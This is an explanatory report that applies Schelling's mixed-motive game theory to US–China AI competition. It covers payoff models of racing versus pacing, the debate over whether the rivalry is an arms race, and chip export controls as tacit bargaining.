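# US–China AI competition as a mixed-motive game

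## What is a mixed-motive game, and why describe the US–China AI rivalry as one?

The United States and China, the two leading powers in artificial intelligence, compete over the technology and also talk to each other about its dangers. Politicians and journalists usually call the competition a race. Some analysts instead call it a mixed-motive game, a situation in which the players' interests are partly shared and partly opposed. The term comes from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions in which each party's best choice depends on what the other does. In their view, each country wants economic and military advantage over the other, but both would lose from a catastrophe, a serious accident or a war that neither intended.

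The choice of description affects policy. If every Chinese gain is an American loss, neither government has any reason to warn the other about a dangerous failure in an AI system. If both governments want to avoid some of the same outcomes, a warning may benefit the one that gives it.

### Three kinds of game

The American economist Thomas Schelling introduced the term "mixed-motive game" in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), a book about bargaining and nuclear strategy. He sorted games by how the players rank the possible outcomes. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so they rank the outcomes in opposite order. In a pure coordination game, they rank the outcomes identically, and their only difficulty is coordinating their actions. A game is mixed-motive if the players agree on which outcome is better in at least one pair and disagree in at least one other pair.

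Schelling illustrates the different kinds of game with Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty, who are on separate trains, out of contact, and must each decide whether to get off at the next station. If Holmes wins by avoiding Moriarty and Moriarty wins by catching Holmes, the game is zero-sum. If both receive a prize for choosing the same station, whichever it is, they are playing a coordination game. If both receive a prize for choosing the same station, but Holmes earns more at one and Moriarty more at another, they are playing a mixed-motive game. Schelling thought most interesting international conflicts were like this last game, and that pure conflict would arise only in "a war of complete extermination".

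Schelling therefore took winning to mean gaining by one's own values, not relative to the adversary. That definition fits AI awkwardly, because a technological lead is always a lead over someone else.

Shared and opposed interests also tend to be involved in the same act. John Strachey, a former British defence minister, told Schelling that before reading the book he had thought the two could be separated. They plainly can't be in AI, where a government that explains to its rival how it tests advanced models may make an accident less likely but may also reveal how capable those models are.

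### Bargaining without an agreement

Rivals who cannot or will not negotiate openly can still reach mutual restraint through actions and signals. Schelling called this tacit bargaining. *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (Schelling, 2005; first published in 1960) gives the example of bomber patrol routes. American aircraft stayed on their own side of certain lines, which the Soviets could presumably recognise and watch. As far as Schelling knew, the two sides had communicated these traffic rules only by following them in flight. Each side had reason to keep to the rules only while the other did, so the arrangement did not depend on trust.

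Tacit bargaining needs a limit that both sides can recognise as the obvious one without discussing it, which Schelling called a focal point. He tested the idea on small, informal samples. In one puzzle, two commanders who cannot communicate must each choose the line their troops will hold, and they fight if the lines overlap or leave a gap. The map shows a river, and 14 of the 22 people who played one commander drew their line along it, as did 14 of the 23 who played the other. Schelling argued that the distinction between atomic and all other weapons worked in the same way in the Korean War. A limit on the size of atomic weapons would have been much harder to hold, because no particular size stands out. Any understanding to develop AI "more slowly" has the same problem, since no particular speed stands out either.

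Threats and promises work only if the other side believes them. A credible commitment is a threat or promise that the other side has reason to believe will be carried out, often because whoever made it has arranged to lose something by backing down. Schelling imagined a buyer who would pay $20,000 for a house but first makes an enforceable bet that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. The seller, who knows about the bet, can then sell to him for $16,000 or not at all. Schelling's Cold War example was the Formosa Resolution of 1955, in which Congress authorised the president to use force to defend Taiwan, putting national honour and prestige behind the threat. Schelling added that a threat of massive destruction deters only if it carries an implicit promise not to destroy an enemy who complies.

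Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin built on these ideas in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). Jervis's *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* quotes their account of arms control as resting on "the possibility of reciprocation and cooperation even between potential enemies" in military matters. Arms control need not mean fewer weapons. Two enemies might both be safer with missiles that can survive an attack, because neither then has to fire first. Arms control also covers unwritten restraint as well as treaties. In the halt in nuclear testing that began in 1958, the United States and the Soviet Union both stopped without a formal agreement, each probably ready to resume if the other did. Schelling counted the pause as arms control, but it was fragile, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961.

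Jervis points out that even hardened cold warriors accepted that the superpowers could negotiate about some things, but Schelling and Halperin surprisingly located the common interest in military policy itself, where most people saw the sharpest conflict. Describing the AI rivalry as a mixed-motive game is an equally strong claim. It means that each country has a stake in how safely the other builds AI, and not just that both profit from trade in farm goods.

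### What the two countries share and what they dispute

In 1960 Schelling listed interests that the United States shared with the Soviet Union. Neither wanted a false alarm, a misunderstanding, a loss of control or a third party to draw it into war. The United States and China share most of these interests when it comes to AI. Neither government gains if people lose control of an advanced AI system, whichever country built it, or if terrorists use a powerful model to attack its cities. Accidents threaten both countries, and one could mistake an accident for an attack and respond with force.

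But the two countries also want things that only one of them can have. Each wants the better-equipped armed forces, and each wants its own companies to win the world's customers. American officials talk most insistently about the technological lead. In June 2026, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the "biggest risk" for America on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). By September, his language was close to that of a zero-sum game, as he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*).

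Bessent took a different tone on November 10 in a speech to the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York, a week before the year's third summit between Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. The Straits Times carried the main passages in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Bessent described a new dialogue on "superintelligence", the Trump administration's preferred word for the technology, meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The two sides expected to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, and they had agreed on a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. But Bessent also warned that American and Chinese interests "will not always coincide". Trump had shown the same mixture of cooperation and rivalry in September,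 when he agreed to the alert system but said he was reluctant to add guardrails that might make the United States lose its leadership.

Bessent discussed misuse by third parties earlier, in a CNBC interview in May that the blog Awesome Capital relayed in *Bessent* (2026). He wanted a protocol to keep AI models away from non-state actors, and said the talks were possible "because we are in the lead". His remark ties the shared interest in preventing misuse to the contest over who leads. If each government will discuss safety only while it is ahead, only one of them will be willing to talk at any given time.

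China's ambassador to Washington, Xie Feng, spoke at the same dinner in November. According to a report by the Chinese-language news site 凤凰网, *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026), Xie called on the two countries to make cooperation the main theme of the relationship and manage their differences properly, and hoped to widen cooperation in trade, science and technology. These reported remarks concern relations in general and do not mention AI, so they are weaker evidence than Bessent's for a mixed-motive view of the technology. Speeches on the eve of a summit are a poor guide to what a government will do, but these show that officials on both sides find it natural to speak of common and conflicting interests together.

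### A worked example

Knowing that the players' interests are mixed is not enough to predict what they will do. Suppose that each country can either race, developing AI as fast as possible, or pace, holding development to a speed that safety work can match. If no disaster happens, each country gets a payoff of 3 if both pace and 2 if both race; if only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. If a disaster happens, both get 0. The probability of disaster is zero if both pace, q1 if only one races, and q2 if both race.

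The expected payoff is the no-disaster payoff multiplied by the chance that no disaster occurs. Racing alone is worth 4 × (1 − q1), pacing alone 1 × (1 − q1), and mutual racing 2 × (1 − q2). Mutual pacing is always worth 3. The table gives one country's expected payoff for four pairs of probabilities. All the figures are this report's own illustrations, not estimates.

| q1 | q2 | Both pace | Race alone | Pace alone | Both race | Resulting game |
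|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 3 | 3.6 | 0.9 | 1.8 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 3 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 1.2 | Stag hunt |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 3 | 3.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 | Chicken |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 3 | 2.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | Pacing is best whatever the other does |

When both probabilities are 10%, a country does better by racing whether the other side paces (3.6 against 3) or races (1.8 against 0.9). Both therefore race and get 1.8 each, though both would prefer the 3 they would get if both paced. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Schelling examined a game with this structure and concluded that players who must choose at the same time can reach the better outcome only if both can make enforceable promises.

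At 40%, the best reply to pacing is to pace (3 against 2.4), and the best reply to racing is to race (1.2 against 0.6). The game is therefore a stag hunt, in which mutual pacing and mutual racing are both equilibria, meaning that neither country gains by changing only its own choice. *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (Myerson 2009) uses a game of this type to explain how rational people get stuck in the worse equilibrium because each expects aggression from the other, which makes aggression the sensible reply. They need a reason to expect restraint, not enforcement. With these numbers, pacing is the better choice once a country thinks the other is more likely than not to pace.

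The rivalry is a game of Chicken when one country racing is fairly safe but both racing is very dangerous. Each country would like to race alone, but would rather give way (a payoff of 0.9) than have both race (0.8). Schelling's example of two dynamite trucks meeting on a road wide enough for one illustrates this well. Committing to race is hazardous because, although the side that commits first wins if the other notices in time, both get their worst outcome if they commit at once.

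In the last row a country does better by pacing even against a rival that races, so restraint needs no bargain at all.

Mutual pacing is an equilibrium if a country whose rival paces does at least as well by pacing as by racing. This requires 3 ≥ 4 × (1 − q1), or q1 ≥ 0.25, where q1 is the chance that a lone racer causes disaster. Below 25%, a country does better by racing when its rival paces, however high q2 is. The threshold rises with the value of racing alone. If that value were 6 instead of 4, the threshold would be 50%.

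If the rival races, racing is the better reply as long as 2 × (1 − q2) is greater than 1 − q1. With q1 at 10%, that holds until q2 reaches 55%, at which point the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to chicken.

All four rows meet Schelling's test for a mixed-motive game, because the countries agree that mutual pacing is better than mutual racing but disagree about which of them should race alone. Calling the rivalry a mixed-motive game is therefore not enough to determine a policy. Nobody knows the true probabilities, so governments act on their beliefs about risk. Those beliefs determine which game they are playing, and they may differ between the two countries. If Washington puts both probabilities at 10% and Beijing puts both at 40%, Washington races whatever Beijing does. Beijing would pace if Washington did, but it does better to race when Washington races. The same happens if the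 beliefs are reversed, so one optimistic government is enough to make both countries race.

### What two players leave out

The calculation treats each country as a single decision-maker, but companies build the leading models. A company that slows development may lose business to a domestic competitor even when its government would gain from restraint. The calculation also leaves out other countries. One of them might race while the two leaders slow down, and allies have their own demands.

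Governments also disagree within themselves. Schelling observed that a government speaks "with many voices", and thought it too much to expect a large bureaucracy and a partisan Congress to hold to one coherent philosophy and convey it faithfully to a suspicious enemy. Two days after Bessent's "biggest risk" remark in June 2026, Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called America "the superhero" and China the "supervillain" of the AI contest (*US is 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest, American officials warn*, 2026, on Senator Jim Banks' site). An official in Beijing who heard Mast in June and Bessent in November would have had to guess which of them represented American policy. Jervis objects more fundamentally that classic arms control theory treats states as interchangeable, when some may be far more aggressive than others. Jervis notes that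 arms control made unprecedented progress while the Soviet Union was liberalising.

Repeating the game also changes the incentives. Suppose the two countries play the first row of the table repeatedly, and each will stop pacing for good once the other races. A country that cheats gains an extra 0.6 once and loses 1.2 in every later round. Pacing then holds if each country values each round at least a third as much as the one before. This assumes that each can see what the other is doing and that there is a next round. There might not be one if cheating once gave a country a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on the others and keep that position.

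### Politics before technology

Gavin (2026), in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, asks what the United States and China can learn from the nuclear rivalry, and doubts that Schelling's ideas were consistent even in their original setting. Strategic stability has no agreed definition, but its core is a balance in which neither side can gain by striking first. Schelling recommended this balance, but he also advised governments to exploit the risk of war, so his advice on coercion conflicted with the aim of reassurance. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, a Schelling memo that reached President Kennedy proposed that any use of nuclear weapons should aim to raise the enemy's sense of risk rather than to win the battle.

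In Gavin's account, a political bargain settled the Berlin question. By 1963 the United States had committed to keeping West Germany from acquiring its own nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union had dropped its demands on West Berlin. There was little strategic stability at the time because America had a large nuclear advantage. Relations worsened later, after the arms treaties of 1972 had supposedly secured that stability. The American promise to protect allies helped stop nuclear weapons from spreading, but it also required forces and plans that made the balance with Moscow less stable.

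Gavin also argues that strategists misread history when they worried so much about accidental war, since deliberate political choices led to the First World War and Pearl Harbor. If that is right, avoiding accidental war deserves less weight as a shared interest than it usually gets. Jervis gives a reason to still count it. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, a local Soviet officer shot down an American U-2 spy plane against Moscow's wishes, which convinced Kennedy that the situation was too dangerous to continue. Even if accidents seldom start wars, they can frighten governments into restraint. Neither argument applies to losing control of an AI system, which has no Cold War precedent.

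Gavin concludes that Washington and Beijing may share an interest in controlling how AI and autonomous weapons affect the balance between them, and how such weapons spread to other states and to non-state actors. But peace comes from political understandings, not from limits on technology alone, and what states want to do with a new technology may matter more than whether they possess it. In the worked example, this would mean looking at the payoffs before the probabilities. The payoff of 1 that a country receives for pacing alone is a guess about how a rival would use its lead, and diplomacy can change that guess without changing any AI system.

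## Is the rivalry an AI race or an arms race?

People who call the rivalry a race usually mean three things: that both countries are trying to reach the same goal, that whoever gets there first gains a decisive advantage, and that each country therefore does best by going as fast as it can. Some of these claims can be true while others are false. Two countries may want the same technology even if coming second does little harm. Even if coming first would be decisive, racing could be a mistake, because the country that is behind might attack before its rival succeeds, or the winner might lose control of what it had built.

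The supposed goal of the race is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as skilled people across intellectual work, or superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all of it. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) says supporters of racing assume that AGI is feasible soon, that controlling it while rivals do not gives a decisive strategic advantage, that national security depends on who gets that advantage, and that some other country is racing or soon will be. If China is not planning to build AGI rapidly, the United States has no urgent need to race.

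### Are both countries trying to reach the same goal?

Some official American bodies describe a race to AGI. In a 2024 report, the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026).

China's published plans put less emphasis on AGI. According to Transformer's spring 2026 article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI strategy, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. It aims to spread AI through industry, chiefly to boost the economy and ease demographic problems. The five-year plan released in March 2026 mentions general AI, but only to say that China will "explore development paths" for it. China's top economic planning body has compared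 AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Beijing also hasn't pooled the country's computing power, which a serious state project to build AGI would require.

Rendall and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from China's behaviour. They see none of the secrecy or technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and no public sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence before the United States. Paul Triolo goes further in *A Costly Illusion of Control* (The Cairo Review, 2025), writing that the companies building China's most advanced models are civilian and have few or no military links. Triolo cites no source for this, and a civilian company's model can still have military uses.

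However, the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. Transformer plays this down by comparing the roughly $2 billion that Zhipu has raised with the $13 billion that Microsoft alone has put into OpenAI, but choosing Zhipu favours its argument. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) mentions that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap towards superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. That figure isn't directly comparable with Microsoft's, because it covers a company's whole programme rather than one investor's stake, but it makes it hard to argue that nobody in China is aiming for superintelligence.

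It is also hard to tell whether China's AI plans reflect its goals or its limited resources. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on computing power would make no sense for Chinese laboratories, which have fewer advanced chips and less capital. A country that wanted superintelligence but lacked the chips might publish much the same plans as one that did not want it. The evidence is good enough to reject the claim that China has openly organised its AI policy around superintelligence, but it is a much weaker guide to what Beijing would do with more chips.

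US officials have not agreed on what winning the race would mean. Transformer quotes Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, dismissing imminent AGI as "a distraction", and David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, defining victory as a world that runs on American technology. By November 2026 the same administration was discussing superintelligence with Beijing. Rendall and colleagues point out that it has also repeatedly loosened chip export controls, which looks odd for a government that believes it is in a sprint.

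### Would arriving first be decisive?

An arms race is a competition in weapons, and many scholars reject the label for AI competition because AI is not a weapon. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. These works tended to reject the label for AI competition as a whole, mainly because AI is a general-purpose technology, one with uses throughout the economy. Matthijs Maas made the same point in 2019. In 2023, Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe compared AI's military effects to those of electricity. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) draws on their account to argue that such technologies spread gradually and across borders, so a country can stay competitive without being at the frontier. Its competitiveness depends on how well its factories, offices and armed forces use the technology.

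Much of this work predates the systems that make the opposite case plausible. AI coding agents already do a crucial part of AI engineering, and Rendall and colleagues think this may be the early stage of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI, unlike electricity, speeds up the research that produces better versions of itself.

The case for a decisive advantage starts from that difference. If AI can do the work of AI researchers, a lead of a few months could grow instead of shrinking, because the leader's systems would improve faster than anyone else's. Large numbers of AI workers could then compress decades of science and engineering into a few years, and economic and technological superiority would become military superiority. The leader might use them to find a rival's submarines and mobile missiles, or to build an impenetrable missile defence, and so remove the threat of nuclear retaliation.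 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that those who have superintelligence "will wield complete dominance over those who don't". On this view, the leader would pull ahead in every field because AI is a general-purpose technology.

Aschenbrenner also responded to safety concerns, arguing that only a country with a comfortable lead can use part of that lead to make its systems safe. Supporters of racing add that safety researchers need advanced models to study, and may need them to help with research, so slowing AI would slow safety work too.

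Several steps in this argument are open to doubt. New weapons still have to go through procurement and production. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligence, and spies might steal the leader's work. Katzke and Futerman add that the leap must be very fast, because other countries would see a gradual one coming and could catch up or interfere. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) base a strategy on interference, arguing that rivals would sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance. A decisive lead may still be possible, but these objections show that having the best model is not enough to get one and that the attempt may provoke an attack.

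Most of these scholars accept that there can still be an arms race in military AI, and Hatz cites Edward Geist (2016), Maas (2019), and Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth (2022) as examples. According to Transformer, the Pentagon's request for AI funding more than doubled between 2021 and 2024, from about $800 million to $1.8 billion, after defence companies had urged more spending to counter China. This increase alone does not establish an arms race, because it covers only the US side. But military AI is dangerous even without superintelligence, because faster automated weapons leave less time to think in a crisis. In 2018 Michael Horowitz was already discussing whether nuclear powers might hand launch decisions to machines.

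### Does each country gain by racing?

Suppose both countries do want superintelligence and a lead would be valuable. Supporters of racing usually treat the choice as a prisoner's dilemma, like the first row of the payoff table in the previous section. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a less gloomy result with a model in which two AI developers can adjust their speed at any time.

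Each developer chooses a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), and its capability is the total of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents safety research and institutional preparedness, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. If neither developer is above the threshold, there is no risk. If the more advanced one is above it, a disaster that permanently ends both developers' profits can happen at any moment, and moving further above the threshold never makes it less likely.

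Until then, a developer's profit grows at a rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a smaller rate β with its rival's, so two developers that advance together both gain. If they pace, keeping level with the threshold, their profits grow at g(α − β). If they race, their profits grow faster, at α − β, but they may lose everything. Fudenberg and Koh express the risk of racing as an "effective hazard", the constant rate of disaster that would give racing from the threshold the same value as it has in the model. The result depends on how this rate compares with two cutoffs, shown here for g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, as in one of the paper's examples.

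| Effective hazard | What can be an equilibrium | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β), here 0.5 | Racing, but not permanent pacing | The extra growth from racing outweighs the risk |
| Between the cutoffs, here 0.5 to 1 | Either racing or pacing | Both prefer pacing, but neither gains by slowing down against a rival that always races |
| Above (1 − g)α, here 1 | Pacing, but not perpetual racing | Even against a rival that always races, a leader gains by slowing down for a while |

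In the lowest range, both developers earn more by racing than by pacing, so they are not trapped. Everyone else loses, but the model leaves those losses out of the developers' profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if developers took those losses into account.

The middle range is a stag hunt. In the example, the effective hazard is 0.9 and future profits are discounted at a rate of 3. Pacing together from the threshold is worth 0.40 for each unit of current profit, while racing together is worth 0.345. A developer with a small lead that slows down until a racing rival catches up gets 0.340, because it gives up its lead for only a short period of safety.

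The developers' starting point also matters. If AI is already far above the safety threshold, waiting for safety to catch up means a long period of lost growth and continuing danger, and the leader keeps racing even under the strategy that Fudenberg and Koh call pacing. High risk therefore does not always lead to restraint in their model. Faster safety progress makes pacing possible at lower levels of risk. If the risk above the threshold is constant, raising g from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the cutoffs to 0.2 and 0.4. But in the middle range, the developers can still get stuck in a race.

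Secrecy makes pacing harder. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a rival sees a new capability only after a fixed delay, when the developer deploys it. A cheat can race unseen during the delay and keep the lead afterwards. Pacing can survive any delay when risk is high, but it cannot last when risk is low, even with full openness. In the middle range, it survives only if the delay is short enough. With the same numbers and a constant hazard of 0.9 above the threshold, their formula gives a maximum delay of about 0.6 units of time, in which a cheat could build a hidden lead of 0.3. They suggest placing outside evaluators inside companies to shorten the delay. Governments would find that harder, since inspections could also expose military secrets.

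The players in this model are profit-maximising firms, and Fudenberg and Koh say only, in a footnote, that their results "might also apply" to the United States and China. Governments may care more than firms about relative position, which would bring β close to α. With constant risk, that shrinks the racing-only range towards nothing, because two countries that advance together gain little on each other. A more zero-sum rivalry would therefore leave more room for restraint, though in more cases that restraint would depend on trust. However, a decisive strategic advantage might end the contest between countries, which no lead in the model can do, and that possibility would leave less room for restraint.

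Katzke and Futerman start from that possibility. They assume that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and put survival first. A government would then have reason to attack a rival that was close to success, and losing control of a system able to defeat any army would be a catastrophe. Even a controlled system could let a few people seize power at home. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the game is a "trust dilemma", another name for a stag hunt.

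Their illustrative payoffs are 10 each for mutual restraint, 1 each for mutual racing, 2 for racing alone and 0 for holding back alone. With these numbers, a country should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. They therefore think verification could be far from perfect, but this depends on their giving mutual restraint a much higher payoff than any other outcome. They also describe a government that decides to build superintelligence because it expects a 10% chance of losing control if it does and a 20% chance that China will build it if it doesn't. Rendall and colleagues doubt that either country would start a war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless, which weakens the case for one of the three dangers.

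*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a paper for the RAND Corporation, starts from a one-off prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation brings the most growth but mutual sabotage is the equilibrium. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated play or pre-emptive strikes makes matters worse. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root includes shared risks that build up over time, such as misuse and loss of control. Repeated play favoured restraint in the previous section's example, but it does not always do so.

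Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, also see a stag hunt, but for a different reason. They think cooperation can make both countries better off because one country's use of an AI model does not stop another from using it. They compare a real race to the game of chicken that two teenagers play with cars in *Rebel Without a Cause*. Their argument works for medicines or translation software, but not for military power, since two countries cannot both have the stronger army. Babic and Wong give no payoffs to show which kind of benefit matters more.

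Roussel and colleagues also account for the size of the lead. In their model, a close contest is the most dangerous because a small increase in speed can change who wins. A clear leader may prefer to pause, but the country behind may then race to overtake it. They expect a mutual pause to become rational as governments come to see losing control as more damaging. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence, though a ban fails in some of the model's outcomes.

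In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that faster development could make the strategic balance more stable. When these formal models allow restraint, they do so because both sides expect to share in a disaster, so a government that does not expect one has no reason to accept the conclusion.

### Does race talk create the race?

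Critics of the word "race" also worry about its effects. Xiao of Tsinghua University in Beijing argues in *Beyond the AI Race* that race language rewards speed over safety and leads each government to read the other's precautions as hostile moves. Triolo calls the arms race a self-fulfilling prophecy. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports that contributors to a Cambridge anthology led by Verity Harding think the framing is powerful less because it is accurate than because it can come true.

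The mechanism is plausible if the game is a stag hunt, but there is little direct evidence for it. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a 2025 conference in Shanghai said the opening line of America's AI Action Plan, which declares a race for "global dominance", made life very hard for people in China who wanted safety guardrails. This is one person's account, and it does not show that any Chinese policy changed. China's statements have also affected America, where alarm began in 2017 when China announced that it meant to become a world leader in AI by 2030.

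The evidence that companies use the race for lobbying is much stronger. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that a California safety bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the AI Action Plan and invoked China in every policy proposal. Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an AGI "Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch".

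All this shows that the story is useful to the people who tell it, but it could still be true. Companies have also used the same story to support opposite policies. Anthropic wanted tighter limits on chip sales to China, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, said America would win by selling them. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whom Transformer names as a key promoter of the race idea, called for the industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up. Altman and other industry leaders soon backed the call, and critics replied that government intervention could mainly protect the firms already in front. If self-interest can explain calls both to race and to slow down, it is a poor test of whether either is right.

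The critics' evidence is also less independent than the number of papers suggests. The Transformer article draws largely on a paper that its author wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, and Rendall and colleagues rely on the same paper for part of their case. Ó hÉigeartaigh was already writing about AI races with Stephen Cave in 2018. Leonard Dung is an author of three of the works discussed here. Transformer discloses that its main funder also supported organisations that helped shape the Biden administration's policy of restricting China's access to chips.

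## Can chip export controls work as tacit bargaining?

The United States restricts sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the machines that make them. These export controls can slow China down regardless of how it behaves (denial), give Washington something to trade (leverage), or show China where a limit lies and what will follow if it crosses it (a signal). One control can't do all three well. Denial works best if China expects the control to last, but leverage works only if Washington is willing to lift it. A signal is hard to read if the control changes for reasons unrelated to China's behaviour.

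### What tacit bargaining needs

In tacit bargaining, rivals seek mutual restraint through their actions. For chip export controls to work as signals in such bargaining, China would have to recognise the limit, Washington would have to adjust the controls in response to China's actions, and each side would have to expect the other to reciprocate restraint. *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control* quotes a 1985 proposal with these features by the physicist Richard Garwin. The United States would temporarily cut its nuclear forces by half, sending half its submarines to the Antarctic and piling 20 metres of earth on half its Minuteman missile silos. If the Soviet Union followed within six weeks, the cuts would become permanent.

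Whether such gestures can ease an arms race depends partly on what each side wants. A country in "deadlock" would rather have both sides build weapons than have both hold back, so no gesture will persuade it to stop building. Even if both sides prefer mutual restraint, they may misread each other. *Arms Races and Cooperation* (Downs, Rocke and Siverson, 1985) examines tacit bargaining, negotiation and unilateral action under four kinds of uncertainty: deliberate misrepresentation, imperfect intelligence, misinterpretation, and problems of control, as when a government cannot make its own agencies follow one policy. Its examples come from arms races that did not end in war, which may make cooperation look easier than it is.

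*Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control* simulates how a rival might respond to a gesture. Suppose each side has been adding 100 missiles a year and one of them adds only 60. A rival that reciprocates adds 60 the next year. A cautious one adds 80, halfway between the two sides' last moves, and one in deadlock adds 100. A country with poor intelligence could easily mistake 80 for 100 and give up. The simulation already assumes some bias, and a larger bias makes tacit bargaining almost impossible.

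### From denial to trade

The October 2022 controls were a policy of denial. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, restricted advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and expanded the rules in 2023 and 2024. *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, from CSIS, a Washington think-tank, says BIS also claimed authority over foreign goods made with American technology. These included Dutch chipmaking machines, until the Dutch government adopted similar controls. The United States also uses its Entity List to restrict what foreign organisations can buy. It added 264 Chinese companies to the list in 2024, compared with an average of 10 a year from 2014 to 2018. Many of the additions punished companies for helping Russia evade controls.

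Beijing could see the limits, but they kept changing. Their stated aims included slowing China's military modernisation, which gave Beijing no obvious way to earn relief. Earlier US practice was closer to tacit bargaining. According to CSIS, the United States had previously adjusted controls only when an adversary changed its behaviour, technology reduced the danger or a new threat appeared.

China built its own system of export controls, modelled heavily on the American one. In 2023 it began requiring licences to export materials such as gallium and germanium. After President Trump announced very high tariffs in April 2025, it added several rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. In May, BIS issued guidance on Huawei's AI chips, and China stopped rare-earth exports to every country. Washington then restricted exports of chip-design software and ethane, which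 is used to make plastics and has no clear security relevance.

The two governments settled in June 2025 with a trade deal. China agreed to license rare-earth exports, and the United States agreed to lift its newest controls and license sales of the H20, a less powerful chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Washington had blocked those sales in April. According to CSIS, the United States also made an implicit commitment not to issue new controls on China. That unwritten commitment resembles tacit bargaining. The decision to undo only the latest round of restrictions does too, because it is an obvious limit that needs little discussion.

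The restraint lasted about three months. In late September, Washington extended its controls to the subsidiaries of Chinese companies already on its lists. Two weeks later, China announced rare-earth controls that applied in other countries in much the same way and included a rule on companies' affiliates. The matching response made the bargain easy to understand, and after talks in Busan both sides suspended their new rules for a year. The American suspension was set to end on November 9, 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). According to CSIS, Washington then paused all export-control actions that might seem to affect China.

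This is the best evidence that chip controls can be part of reciprocal restraint. But the two governments were restraining their use of export controls, and neither had agreed to develop AI more slowly or test it more carefully. Negotiators also arranged the main exchanges, which makes this weaker evidence for tacit bargaining.

### The H200 and overseas data centres

In January 2026, Washington loosened its controls further. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), ended the presumption that BIS would refuse licences to sell China Nvidia's H200, a much more capable chip than the H20, and other chips of similar or lower performance. BIS would now judge each application separately. This applied only to chips within a "total processing performance" (TPP) limit of 21,000 and a ceiling on memory speed.

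An exporter had to show that the sales would not delay chips for American customers, and that its sales to China and Macau would not exceed half its sales of the same product for use in the United States. An independent American laboratory had to test the chips, and buyers had to guard against unauthorised remote use. None of these conditions depended on how China developed AI, so the rule was not an offer to reward Chinese restraint. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) reports that Trump also put a 25% tariff on H200 chips, which makes the decision look more like commercial policy.

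China did not buy many H200 chips. In November 2026 Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He thought China was trying to build its own chips but was probably many years behind. Beijing may have been refusing to become dependent again on a supplier that could cut it off, or it may have been holding out for better chips. Low orders fit both explanations, which is the problem of interpretation that Downs and colleagues describe.

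China's other moves are easier to interpret. In August, after American restrictions unrelated to chips, its commerce ministry tightened controls on drone parts and took several other steps. *China's countermeasures against US generally restrained* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, reported the ministry's warning that new American restrictions would bring further countermeasures. This was an explicit attempt to tie China's response to American behaviour, though China could call its retaliation restrained whether or not it was.

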